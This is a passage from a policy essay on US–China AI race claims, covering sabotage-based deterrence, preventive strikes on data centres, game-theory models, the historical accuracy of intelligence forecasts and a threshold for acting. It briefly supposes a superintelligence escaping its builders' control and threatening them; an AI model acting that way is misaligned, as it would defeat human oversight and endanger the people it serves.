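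In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early reply from RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that each side would watch the other anxiously, with little idea of when the critical moment had come, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A false positive could then start a war. Schmidt's own reversal over China's progress in 2024 shows how quickly such judgements can change.

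Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets.

Researchers disagree about whether inspectors could tell the difference. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect a superintelligence project to be "highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications". Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think civilian and military AI are so intertwined that verification would expose both countries' military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems visibly different, for example by running them on distinct hardware. Katzke and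 Futerman may be right about a walled-off government laboratory. But the companies now trying to build AGI also sell chatbots and coding tools, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's description better.

### Halting the project without starting a war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. To keep a confrontation limited, they want each government to say in advance how it would respond and to build large data centres far from cities.

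The mildest responses also deter the least. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war because the victim may not notice it, but a government that thinks its project failed by accident has received no warning. AI projects also fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government could blame its rival for such a failure. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, adds that a threat to retaliate does little to deter attackers who expect to stay anonymous.

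Open attacks send a clearer message but may not halt the project. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that such buildings are vulnerable, but neither host country had nuclear weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also points out that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack, which gives a reckless government a reason to hurry.

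The threat also has to reach the people who make the decisions. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that treating China as a single decision-maker is fairly accurate, but that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. A Chinese warning might alarm the US government without slowing a company in California. IAPS does expect the government to take a bigger role if China starts sabotaging projects.

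A sharper disagreement concerns whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 so that both stayed vulnerable. Mazarr thinks they draw the wrong lesson from the Cold War. He thinks peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after any attack, which meant neither could gain by striking first.

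Both are right about part of the history. The 1972 treaty left most cities exposed, while each superpower worked hard to protect the missiles it would retaliate with. Leaving a data centre exposed may restrain its owner if the centre is mainly a means of dominating others, but it invites an attack if a country depends on the centre for its own defence. Unfortunately, the same data centre could serve both purposes.

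### When leaders would consider an attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash asked what would make leaders consider preventive force. In *Import AI 430*, Clark quotes the four variables in the final version of their study.

One variable is the power shift that leaders expect. A large, fast and lasting shift is the most dangerous, but if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. Leaders also judge how well each preventive step would work and, separately, how much their country would lose by taking it. The last variable is whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that grows stronger but never attacks, which is the central danger in Fearon's commitment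 problem.

These variables correspond to the five parts of a forecast. The power shift combines capability, timing and decisiveness. The inevitability of conflict is a judgement about intent, and the other two variables concern whether acting would help. All four depend on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believed this and thought they could avoid a general war.

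Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an uncomfortable choice in whether to tell leaders how powerful AGI could be. Telling them prepares them for it, but may also make them more likely to attack. The choice is easier if the people who brief leaders also explain how uncertain a lasting advantage is.

In the final version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash still judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also repeat a less expected finding, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what AGI could do, whereas a state worried about a rival's future AGI would have only a forecast. The United States was in a comparable position between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb,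 but it did not attack the Soviet Union.

### Why the case for racing implies a risk of war

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that people who want the United States to race usually make: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and understand this. They do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect China to see an American project as a threat to its survival, and perhaps to attack the project. China might reason that a limited cyber or conventional attack would be less dangerous than letting the United States finish.

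They allow three exceptions. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but that contradicts the second assumption. The United States might keep the project secret, which is unlikely at the scale required. Or China might believe it could win the race itself.

The third exception implies that China has less reason to attack while the race is close, because it still hopes to win. If chip export controls or a crash programme gave the United States a large lead, that hope would fade and China would have more reason to attack. On race supporters' own assumptions, then, a lead large enough to make the United States safe from losing the race would also expose it to attack.

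Katzke and Futerman describe two more dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. A country could lose control of its superintelligence, and any system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would then threaten that country too. If the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system might become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

These dangers lower the value of winning, which changes each country's incentives. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 4, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If racing alone is worth 5, each country does better to race whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth only 3, a country does better to hold back whenever it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above two in three. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Inspections could resolve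 it by making each country more confident that the other is holding back, but in a prisoner's dilemma that confidence alone does not help.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes several versions of the game and adds dangers such as misuse or misaligned AI, which could create conditions for cooperation. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Such results depend on the values a model assumes, and game theory cannot establish which values Xi and Trump hold.

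### Nuclear deterrence and short-lived advantages

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that either country would attack. In the two-period model of the commitment problem, war reduced the declining state's payoff by 0.1 per period. Against a nuclear power, the reduction might be 0.8. Even with a 0.9 chance of winning, war in the first period would be worth 2 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.2, while peace would be worth up to 1 even to a state that expected to lose everything in the second period. Leaders could still attack if they expected to lose far less from a limited strike than from a war, or if they thought that falling behind would mean the destruction of their country.

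Fearon disputes the second of these beliefs. He argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* extends the argument to conventional war, where AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories between great powers difficult. Even if Fearon is right, leaders could still act on the opposite belief. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces.

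Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would become especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They conclude that the effect of AGI on international relations is very hard to predict. Their point about science fiction may already be weakening, since Trump now says that whoever wins AI wins.

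Spies could make any lead short-lived, an objection that Rendall and colleagues credit to an earlier paper by two of them and to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. This objection is hard to reconcile with MAIM. If spying is good enough to show exactly when a project becomes dangerous, it may also be good enough to steal the results, and a government that can copy its rival's AI has less need to sabotage it. But a stolen model is little help if the leader needs only a few weeks to do something irreversible.

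### Resilience and mutual assurance

Mazarr bases his alternative to MAIM on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories to make things, so no single moment would offer a chance of total dominance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants the country to disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and to prepare society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents.

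The promise is the weakest part because of the commitment problem. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough. Protection does not depend on trust, and it would help against terrorists or a runaway AI system as well as China.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies even less on a particular forecast. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes. The Gaither panel's 1957 advice to protect American bombers also had the merit of relying little on a particular forecast. But resilience does not stop a rival from building an AI it cannot control, which is one of the two dangers Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

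| Position | Part of the forecast it relies on most | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: threats of sabotage deter a bid for dominance | Whether action would help | Rivals cannot recognise the threshold in time, or cannot halt the project |
| Katzke and Futerman: racing invites attack | Decisiveness, and rivals' awareness of it | AI brings only gradual military gains, or rivals do not expect more |
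| Fearon: nuclear deterrence survives AGI | Decisiveness | AGI can disarm a nuclear power, or leaders wrongly think it can |
| Toner and others: espionage erodes any lead | Timing, meaning how long the advantage lasts | The leader can do something irreversible first |
| Mazarr: resilience and assurance are enough | Timing, meaning how suddenly the advantage arrives | AI research speeds up abruptly |

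### What simulation exercises have found

RAND has run hundreds of "Day After" games, in which officials, executives and academics respond to imagined crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on a series in which players acted as the National Security Council during a biological crisis that AI had made possible. The exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably not feasible. Players consistently prioritized resilience, including medical countermeasures and better detection of threats.

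This mildly supports Mazarr's argument, since halting one project gains governments little if they cannot contain the capability. But resilience is a natural response to a disease, and the players did not face a rival about to overtake them or bear the consequences of their decisions.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, thinks that after a surprise Chinese breakthrough the government should consider even military strikes on data centres, whether or not China had already developed AGI. He also warns that AGI may arrive gradually and without being observed. In that case, participants in the exercise, like real officials, would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power without knowing how close it was to AGI.

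## How the cases compare and how accurate such forecasts are

Governments have overestimated some rivals and underestimated others, and have often been right about one part of a forecast and wrong about another. The table compares the main cases on these five parts: capability, intent, timing, how decisive the advantage would be, and whether acting would help. It leaves out parts that nobody can judge.

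| Forecast | Action | Right | Wrong | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914: Russia will be too strong for Germany by 1917 | Germany risked a great war, then began it | Capability; the timing was plausible | Whether war would help | Germany lost |
| 1939–42: Germany may build an atomic bomb first | Manhattan Project | Capability, in part (Germany had the physicists) | Intent and timing | Captured papers and scientists |
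| 1948–49: the first Soviet bomb will probably come in 1953 | No attack | Intent | Timing, by almost four years | Soviet test in 1949 |
| 1950: the Soviet Union may be ready to attack by 1954 | Arms build-up | Capability was growing | Size of the stockpile | 1954 passed; later evidence on the stockpile |
| 1955–61: the Soviet Union will lead in bombers, then in ICBMs | Arms build-up | Soviet industry could build both | Numbers, timing and intent | Aerial and satellite photographs |
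| 1961–64: a nuclear China will be much more dangerous | Plans for an attack, which Johnson rejected | Capability | Intent | China's behaviour after its test |
| 1960s: the Soviet Union will settle for a few hundred ICBMs | None | Silos already under construction | Intent | Satellite counts of new silos |
| After 1969: the United States is secretly making germ weapons | Soviet biological weapons programme | Capability | Intent | Some leaders probably knew; Alibek changed his mind after a visit in 1991 |
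| 1981: Iraq's reactor will soon give it a bomb | Israeli air strike | Intent, probably | Timing, probably; the value of the strike is disputed | Inspections after the 1991 war |
| 1981–83: Japan's reasoning machines will dominate computing | Research programmes | Intent, in part | Capability and timing | Japan's published results |
| 2002: Iraq has banned weapons and is building more | Invasion | Saddam's long-term wishes, in part | Capability and timing | Search after the invasion |
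| 1992–2026: Iran will soon have a bomb | Sabotage, sanctions, air strikes | Capability, eventually | Timing, and the assumption that Iran had decided to build one | Dates passed; inspections |

Forecasters tended to do well with things they could observe, and badly with hidden programmes, untried technology and decisions that leaders had not yet made. This pattern fits more of the cases than the idea that forecasters judge a rival's capability better than its intent. They often did judge capability better, as American analysts did with China's bomb and with Soviet missiles in the 1960s. But in at least four of the twelve cases (the first Soviet bomb, Japan's computers, and Iraq in 1981 and 2002), they were broadly right about what the rival wanted and wrong about what it could do or when.

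Overestimating a threat often encouraged agencies to underestimate a later one, and vice versa. The missile gap probably contributed to later underestimates, and Iraq's success in hiding its nuclear programme in the 1980s probably contributed to later overestimates. When judging a forecast, it helps to know which mistake the agency is currently trying not to repeat.

Leaders seldom studied whether acting would help as carefully as they studied the rival. American officials did in 1950 and 1964. They concluded that an attack would gain too little, and both presidents held back. These two cases can't show that the studies caused the restraint, because a president who is reluctant to attack may also be more willing to hear about its drawbacks.

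New evidence settled most of these disputes, often after the government had acted. Dissenters had sometimes been right much earlier, as the US Army was about Soviet missiles in 1960 and the Energy Department was about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but they could not prove it without photographs or inspectors.

The table can't show how often such forecasts fail, because historians write about wars and scandals and rarely about uneventful correct forecasts, such as one that Norway would not build a bomb. To find an error rate, researchers have to collect large numbers of judgements, including routine ones.

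### Quick judgements by officials

The largest collection is in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), which surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials studying at four defence colleges. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each assigned probabilities to 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgements.

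Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, while those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 per cent of officials did worse than 0.25. The officials did know something, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. For example, a person who says 90 per cent and is right 57 per cent of the time averages about 0.35 on those answers.

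Friedman also ran an experiment on false positives. He asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such questions, their sum averaged 110 per cent, and it exceeded 100 per cent on 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Friedman suggests this may have affected the analysts who asked whether Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges. They might have done better to divide their confidence between centrifuges, rockets and other uses.

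The officials answered quickly and had nothing at stake, so the 57 per cent figure measures their intuition, not the failure rate of intelligence reports. It also depends on the questions, since people tend to be more overconfident about hard ones. Most of the questions concerned present facts, and the officials did even worse on forecasts, although those questions may have been harder.

Friedman argues that intuitions matter anyway, because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders often skip the analysis. His example is the Bush administration's assumption that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq, which senior officials made little systematic effort to check. He also found that overconfidence can be reduced. Officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' mistakes scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not. Lower scores are better, so the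 reading helped, but 0.274 is still worse than the score for answering 50 per cent to every question.

### Written intelligence estimates

Analysts who write forecasts for a living, and have to defend them, seem to be much more accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that fifteen Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. One forecast, for example, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50 per cent to something that happened or below 50 per cent to something that didn't.

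These analysts were underconfident. The correction that best fitted their record raised a stated probability of 75 per cent to 90 per cent. They hedged most on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, whereas one would expect people trying to convince others of a threat to do the reverse. Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were careful because they had to answer to managers and sceptical readers. Managers reviewed each forecast, and colleagues often commented on it. Most preventive action depends on forecasts that look further ahead than these, which generally covered a year or less.

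*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines judgements closer to the historical cases, namely what American intelligence agencies wrote between 1957 and 1966 about whether foreign countries wanted nuclear weapons, usually looking ten years ahead. In close to 80 per cent of the 199 testable judgements, the agencies put the probability on the right side of 50 per cent. That share rose from 39 per cent in 1957 to 56 per cent in 1958 and 92 per cent in 1960. Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* also shows how often the agencies' more confident judgements came true.

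| Chance given by the agencies | True in 1957–58 | True in 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 judgements | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

In the 1950s the agencies were about as overconfident as Friedman's officials, but a few years later they were fairly well calibrated. This was partly because they predicted less often that a country would seek a bomb. They did so in about three-quarters of their judgements in 1957–58 and a third in the 1960s. Few countries sought one, so this change alone would have raised the agencies' score. But their predictions that a country would seek one also became more accurate, going from 44 per cent right to 84 per cent.

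Miller attributes the improvement in the estimates to learning from early failures. Spy satellites are a poor explanation, because the estimates improved for American allies whose programmes the satellites did not target. President Kennedy's concern about the spread of nuclear weapons came too late to explain the improvement. However, few of the ten-year forecasts made in 1957 could have been settled by 1960, so the agencies must have learned from something besides final outcomes. The improvement was greatest for countries they had marked as intelligence targets in 1958, which suggests that they both collected better information and reasoned better about it. The judgements also overlap considerably, with 40 of the 199 about Japan or West Germany.

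Researchers disagree about whether the remaining errors are mostly overestimates or underestimates. The political scientist Alexander Bollfrass compared American, British and German records and reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 per cent of the time. He found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, though he treats Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

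Alexander Montgomery-Amo reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Koch, Montgomery-Amo studied sixteen countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons and found that the United States had overestimated nine of them. He blames existing policy for many of the errors, and notes that American warnings about North Korea grew more ominous as relations got worse. *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper that also covers sixteen countries, found that overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, says that most forecasts since the start of the Cold War were too pessimistic, and that independent experts were worse in this respect than intelligence agencies.

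### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted. Suppose analysts correctly say twenty times that Norway will not seek a bomb, and exaggerate Iraq's programme once. They are right in 95 per cent of their judgements, but a study limited to countries with weapons programmes would exclude Norway, leaving only the overestimate of Iraq. Miller's method is closer to counting every judgement, and Montgomery-Amo's is closer to counting only countries with weapons programmes.

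They also asked about different things. Miller tested judgements of intent, whereas Montgomery-Amo looked at how far programmes had got. The period matters too, because the many false alarms Miller found for 1957 and 1958 came before the years in which Bollfrass found mostly underestimates. It is also easier to be on the right side of 50 per cent than to be well calibrated. An analyst who gives a 60 per cent chance to things that are almost certain will nearly always be on the right side, but will be badly underconfident.

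These differences do not fully resolve the conflict between Bollfrass and Montgomery-Amo. In 2010 Montgomery-Amo counted North Korea among the overestimates, partly because he doubted American claims that it was enriching uranium. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant. Bollfrass later used North Korea as an example of underestimation, so a country's classification can depend on when it is assessed.

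Friedman's results and those of Mandel and Barnes are easier to reconcile, because a lone official answering a survey is likely to be overconfident, while a trained analyst whose manager reviews every forecast may be too cautious. But review doesn't guarantee accuracy. The American intelligence agencies wrote their October 2002 estimate on Iraq together and were still wrong. Even a good estimate has to reach leaders, and they may prefer their own intuition.

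Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a study of nuclear estimates about India and Argentina, found that analysts did not habitually exaggerate the danger but were more likely to do so when they expected an arms race. Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, American agencies thought it more likely than not that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought India could have about a dozen by 1970, but it had no such arsenal for another two decades. Western analysts later missed India's preparations for its 1974 test, partly because they were still preoccupied with China and assumed India would act mainly in response to outside threats.

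The study also supports the view that intent is harder to judge than capability, and Bollfrass found that more information about intent did not reliably improve estimates. But two countries are a narrow basis for a rule, and Argentina is a partial exception. American analysts missed, or at least did not report, its secret enrichment plant, though they correctly judged that a bomb would do little for its defence.

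Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, tested forecasts over as long as 25 years. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and other forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and in 1997 they also asked which borders would change. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, though specialists did so by less. Both underestimated how often borders would change, and specialists were no more accurate than the others. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects. The samples were tiny, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, but the results are a reason not to assume that experts always exaggerate change or that expertise in one subject carries over to another.

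Most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Few agencies could therefore say which of these biases they have.

### Belfield's warning to AI researchers

Belfield applied some of this history to AI in his essay *Are you really in a race?*. Szilárd helped to start the atomic bomb project, and Ellsberg worked at RAND on how to counter the missile gap. Both hated nuclear weapons but took part because they believed in a race that did not exist. Belfield fears that people who worry about AI safety will do the same. They may believe that a careless or authoritarian rival has a real chance of reaching AGI first, and then call for a crash programme of their own.

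Ellsberg recalled working seventy-hour weeks at RAND among colleagues who felt they were saving the world and knew more about the danger than generals or presidents did. He and another young analyst declined to join its generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield finds the atmosphere familiar, and has heard people working on AI risk say the same about their own pensions. The resemblance suggests that such a group would find it hard to notice a mistake, but it can't show that today's forecasts are wrong, since people who correctly foresee a disaster might also ignore their pensions.

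He advises checking that a rival programme exists, being wary when people insist on secrecy, and remembering that a crash programme cannot succeed without scientists. Scientists can refuse to argue for one, and they can leave, as Rotblat did.

A commenter, Stefan, objected that two cases chosen because they fit the argument can't establish a general tendency to overestimate enemies. Belfield had mentioned forecasts that underestimated Soviet progress toward a first bomb, but he didn't use them in his conclusions. He replied that he meant only to give researchers a cautionary tale to remember when told they are in a race, not to show whether overestimation or underestimation is more common.

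Stefan's objection is right, and the record of underestimates, from the Soviet bomb to Iraq before 1991, supports it. Alarmist mistakes also come to mind first because more has been written about them. In 1974 Wohlstetter complained that the missile gap had produced "a substantial confessional literature" by people who had helped to create the myth. Ellsberg's memoir, one of Belfield's two main sources, is a later example. The longer run of low forecasts in the 1960s attracted much less attention.

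Another commenter, Christian, thought hindsight made the sceptics look wiser than they were. In 1941 nobody could rule out a Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb, and the Allies had to consider what that would mean. A sceptic who always denied there was a race would have been right about Germany in 1942 and about the missile gap, but wrong about Soviet germ weapons. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible. He was more struck that the build-ups continued after officials learned the truth in 1944 and 1961. This claim is narrower than the one in his title but better supported.

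### How AI differs from bombs and missiles

Analysts can test many of China's best AI models, while American agencies could not test Soviet missiles in 1960, but the next step in AI is harder to forecast. After 1945, forecasters knew that an atomic bomb worked, roughly what it took to build one and what it would do to a city. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AGI, so forecasts of a Chinese AGI resemble the 1939 fears of a German bomb more than later forecasts of a Soviet or Chinese one.

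Forecasts about AGI are also harder to check. Tetlock and colleagues asked in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out a test, and could mark the answers in 2022. People disagree about what would count as AGI, so a prediction that China will have it by 2030 could end in an argument about definitions. Even with nuclear weapons, Miller had to leave out 54 judgements, about a fifth of the total, because words such as "could" and "might" made them untestable.

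Nuclear analysts also had international inspections to draw on, which do not exist for AI. Bollfrass found that stricter inspections tended to go with better intelligence estimates. He also found that estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and for those that relied heavily on imports. China's AI industry is large and complex, and its companies still want foreign chips. Belfield suggests watching for researchers who stop publishing, for where computing power is and who uses it, and for government spending. Flerov noticed the Manhattan Project because researchers had stopped publishing, but an AI researcher may also stop because an employer wants to protect a product.

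People who forecast Chinese AI usually start by assuming a race, and the same assumption accompanied exaggerated estimates of India. Friedman's experiment points to a similar risk of overestimation, because an official who considers only whether China is racing to AGI will probably give a race a higher probability than one who has to divide 100 per cent between a race, a search for commercial uses and a mixture of the two. Neither finding shows that the race claim is false.

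Some AI forecasts can be checked sooner than those of 1957, when American agencies were mostly looking ten years ahead. Companies now release new models so often that a forecast of the frontier gap can be checked within months. An agency that tracked its accuracy would soon know how well it predicts the test results of Chinese models. It would learn much less about how well it predicts Xi Jinping's decisions, a question that seldom comes up, or whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead, a question that may come up only once.

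## What evidence should be required before acting on an AI race claim

Governments will never have a long track record of forecasts about the first AGI to learn from, but they still have to decide how to respond to race claims. How sure they should be depends on the action they are considering. For example, bombing a data centre may require a much stronger forecast than improving security at one.

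### A threshold for acting

Suppose officials warn that China will reach AGI first and use it to do great harm. Let p be the probability that they are right and L the loss they predict. The government could take an action that costs c and would prevent a share e of the loss. If the officials are wrong, the action does extra harm h, perhaps by starting a race that would not otherwise have happened.

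Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. Acting has an expected loss of

c + p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)h.

Acting is therefore better when

p > (c + h) / (eL + h).

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers here are illustrative. Let L be 100, c 5 and h 15. If the action would prevent 30 per cent of the loss, the government should act when p is above 0.44. If it would prevent only 10 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.80.

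An official who is 90 per cent sure of the forecast would act in both cases. But when the officials in Friedman's survey claimed to be 90 per cent sure, they were right only 57 per cent of the time. If this official is equally overconfident, the forecast has a 0.57 probability of being right, which is above the threshold of 0.44 but below the threshold of 0.80. Forecasts by analysts whose managers review their work may need a smaller correction for overconfidence, so it matters who made the forecast and how.

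The threshold can also exceed 1. An action that does 5 units of harm and prevents 4 is not worth taking even if the forecast is certain to be true. NSC-68 rejected preventive war partly for this kind of reason.

The term e already accounts for whether acting would help. The other four parts of a forecast belong in p: China must be able to build AGI, be trying to build it first, get there before the United States, and gain a lasting advantage. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, p is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 0.41, just short of 0.44. For p to reach 0.80, the government would have to be about 95 per cent sure of every step.

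### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Cheney said that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind called this the one percent doctrine. People can argue the same way about AI. If losing the race might mean permanent domination by a dictatorship, even a small chance of losing seems to justify almost any response.

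Large stakes lower the threshold for acting. If L is 10,000 instead of 100, e is 0.3, and c and h stay at 5 and 15, the government should act on any chance above 0.7 per cent. Christian relied on stakes of this kind when he defended the 1941 decision in a comment on *Are you really in a race?*

But h is unlikely to stay small when L is so large. If China is not racing, an American crash programme might persuade it to start. Companies in a hurry might also neglect safety and lose control of what they build, which could be as bad as anything the forecast predicted. Some of that danger would exist even if the forecast were true, but the American programme would add less to it because China would be rushing to build AGI anyway. If h is 3,000, as much as the action would save, the threshold returns to 50 per cent. Even if h is only 300, the threshold is 9 per cent.

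Treating a small chance as a certainty is another mistake. When L is 10,000 and e is 0.3, acting against a one per cent chance is worth at most 30, but someone who treated the danger as certain would value the same action at up to 3,000. The doctrine also contradicts itself. A crash programme surely has at least a one per cent chance of ending in disaster, so a government that followed the doctrine consistently would have to both start the programme and ban it.

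### How acting changes the forecast

The formula treats p as fixed, but the rival may respond to what the government does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a feedback loop in which each country's decision to speed up pressures the other to do the same. In their model, two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that diverts resources from reducing risks, and they can end up in a prisoner's dilemma. The model assumes the two governments see the same benefits and risks, so it does not cover a race that begins because one misjudges the other.

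Suppose that p is 0.57 and that acting would prevent 30 per cent of a loss of 100, at a cost of 5. Let h again be 15, but exclude the harm from provoking the rival, which would otherwise be counted twice. The expected loss is 57 from doing nothing and about 51 from acting. But if acting raises p, the chance that China races, by 11 points to 0.68, the expected loss from acting also exceeds 57, and acting is a mistake.

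Officials could allow for China's reaction by asking analysts for two probabilities, one for what China will do if the United States acts and one for what China will do if it doesn't. Both will be hard to estimate, but asking for only one amounts to assuming that China will not react.

### Stronger evidence for more harmful steps

A government that is unsure about a race has many options besides ignoring it and launching a crash programme. The table gives illustrative values for five steps against a predicted loss of 100.

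| Step | c | h | e | Threshold | What officials should know first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 2% | That the answer could change a decision |
| Protecting AI projects from theft and sabotage | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 10% | That someone capable might attack them |
| Export controls | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 40% | That the goods matter for the feared capability and are hard to replace |
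| Crash programme | 10 | 40 | 0.4 | 63% | That the rival is making a serious effort, and that existing companies would probably lose to it |
| Attack | 30 | 60 | 0.4 | 90% | That the danger is close, and that the attack would end it for a long time without causing a wider war |

Other people would choose other numbers, but the order is harder to dispute. Good security is worth having whether or not Xi Jinping wants AGI, while an attack is justified only if almost every part of the forecast is right. The expected harm from attacking a nuclear power could easily be above 40, and then no evidence about the rival's plans would be strong enough to justify it.

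Irreversible steps need stronger evidence because a government cannot limit the harm once it discovers a mistake. It cannot take back an air strike, for example. It can lift an export control after a year, though the rival may by then have invested in replacements. Crash programmes fall in between. A government can cancel one in principle, but Roosevelt's atomic bomb programme continued after the German threat had disappeared.

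Gathering information is often worth more than the low threshold for doing it suggests. In the earlier example, where e is 0.3, c is 5 and h is 15, acting at once has an expected gain of 2.5 if p is 0.5. If the government could first learn for certain whether the forecast was true, it would act only on a true forecast, and its expected gain would be 12.5.

Supporters of quick action will reply that the opportunity to act may pass in the meantime. That is sometimes true, and they should estimate how much less effective action would be after a delay. If waiting six months reduced e from 0.3 to 0.2, the government would still do better to find out first, with an expected gain of 7.5. If waiting reduced e to 0.05, it would do better to act at once. Real intelligence is never this conclusive, so these gains are upper limits.

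Companies face a similar decision when they consider cutting safety work to stay ahead of a Chinese competitor, but much of the harm from a false alarm falls on other people. If a company counted only a fifth of h, its threshold would be 24 per cent when society's is 44 per cent. The company could be sincere about the race and still act too readily, which is a reason for outsiders to set the standard.

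### Signs of a Chinese effort to reach AGI first

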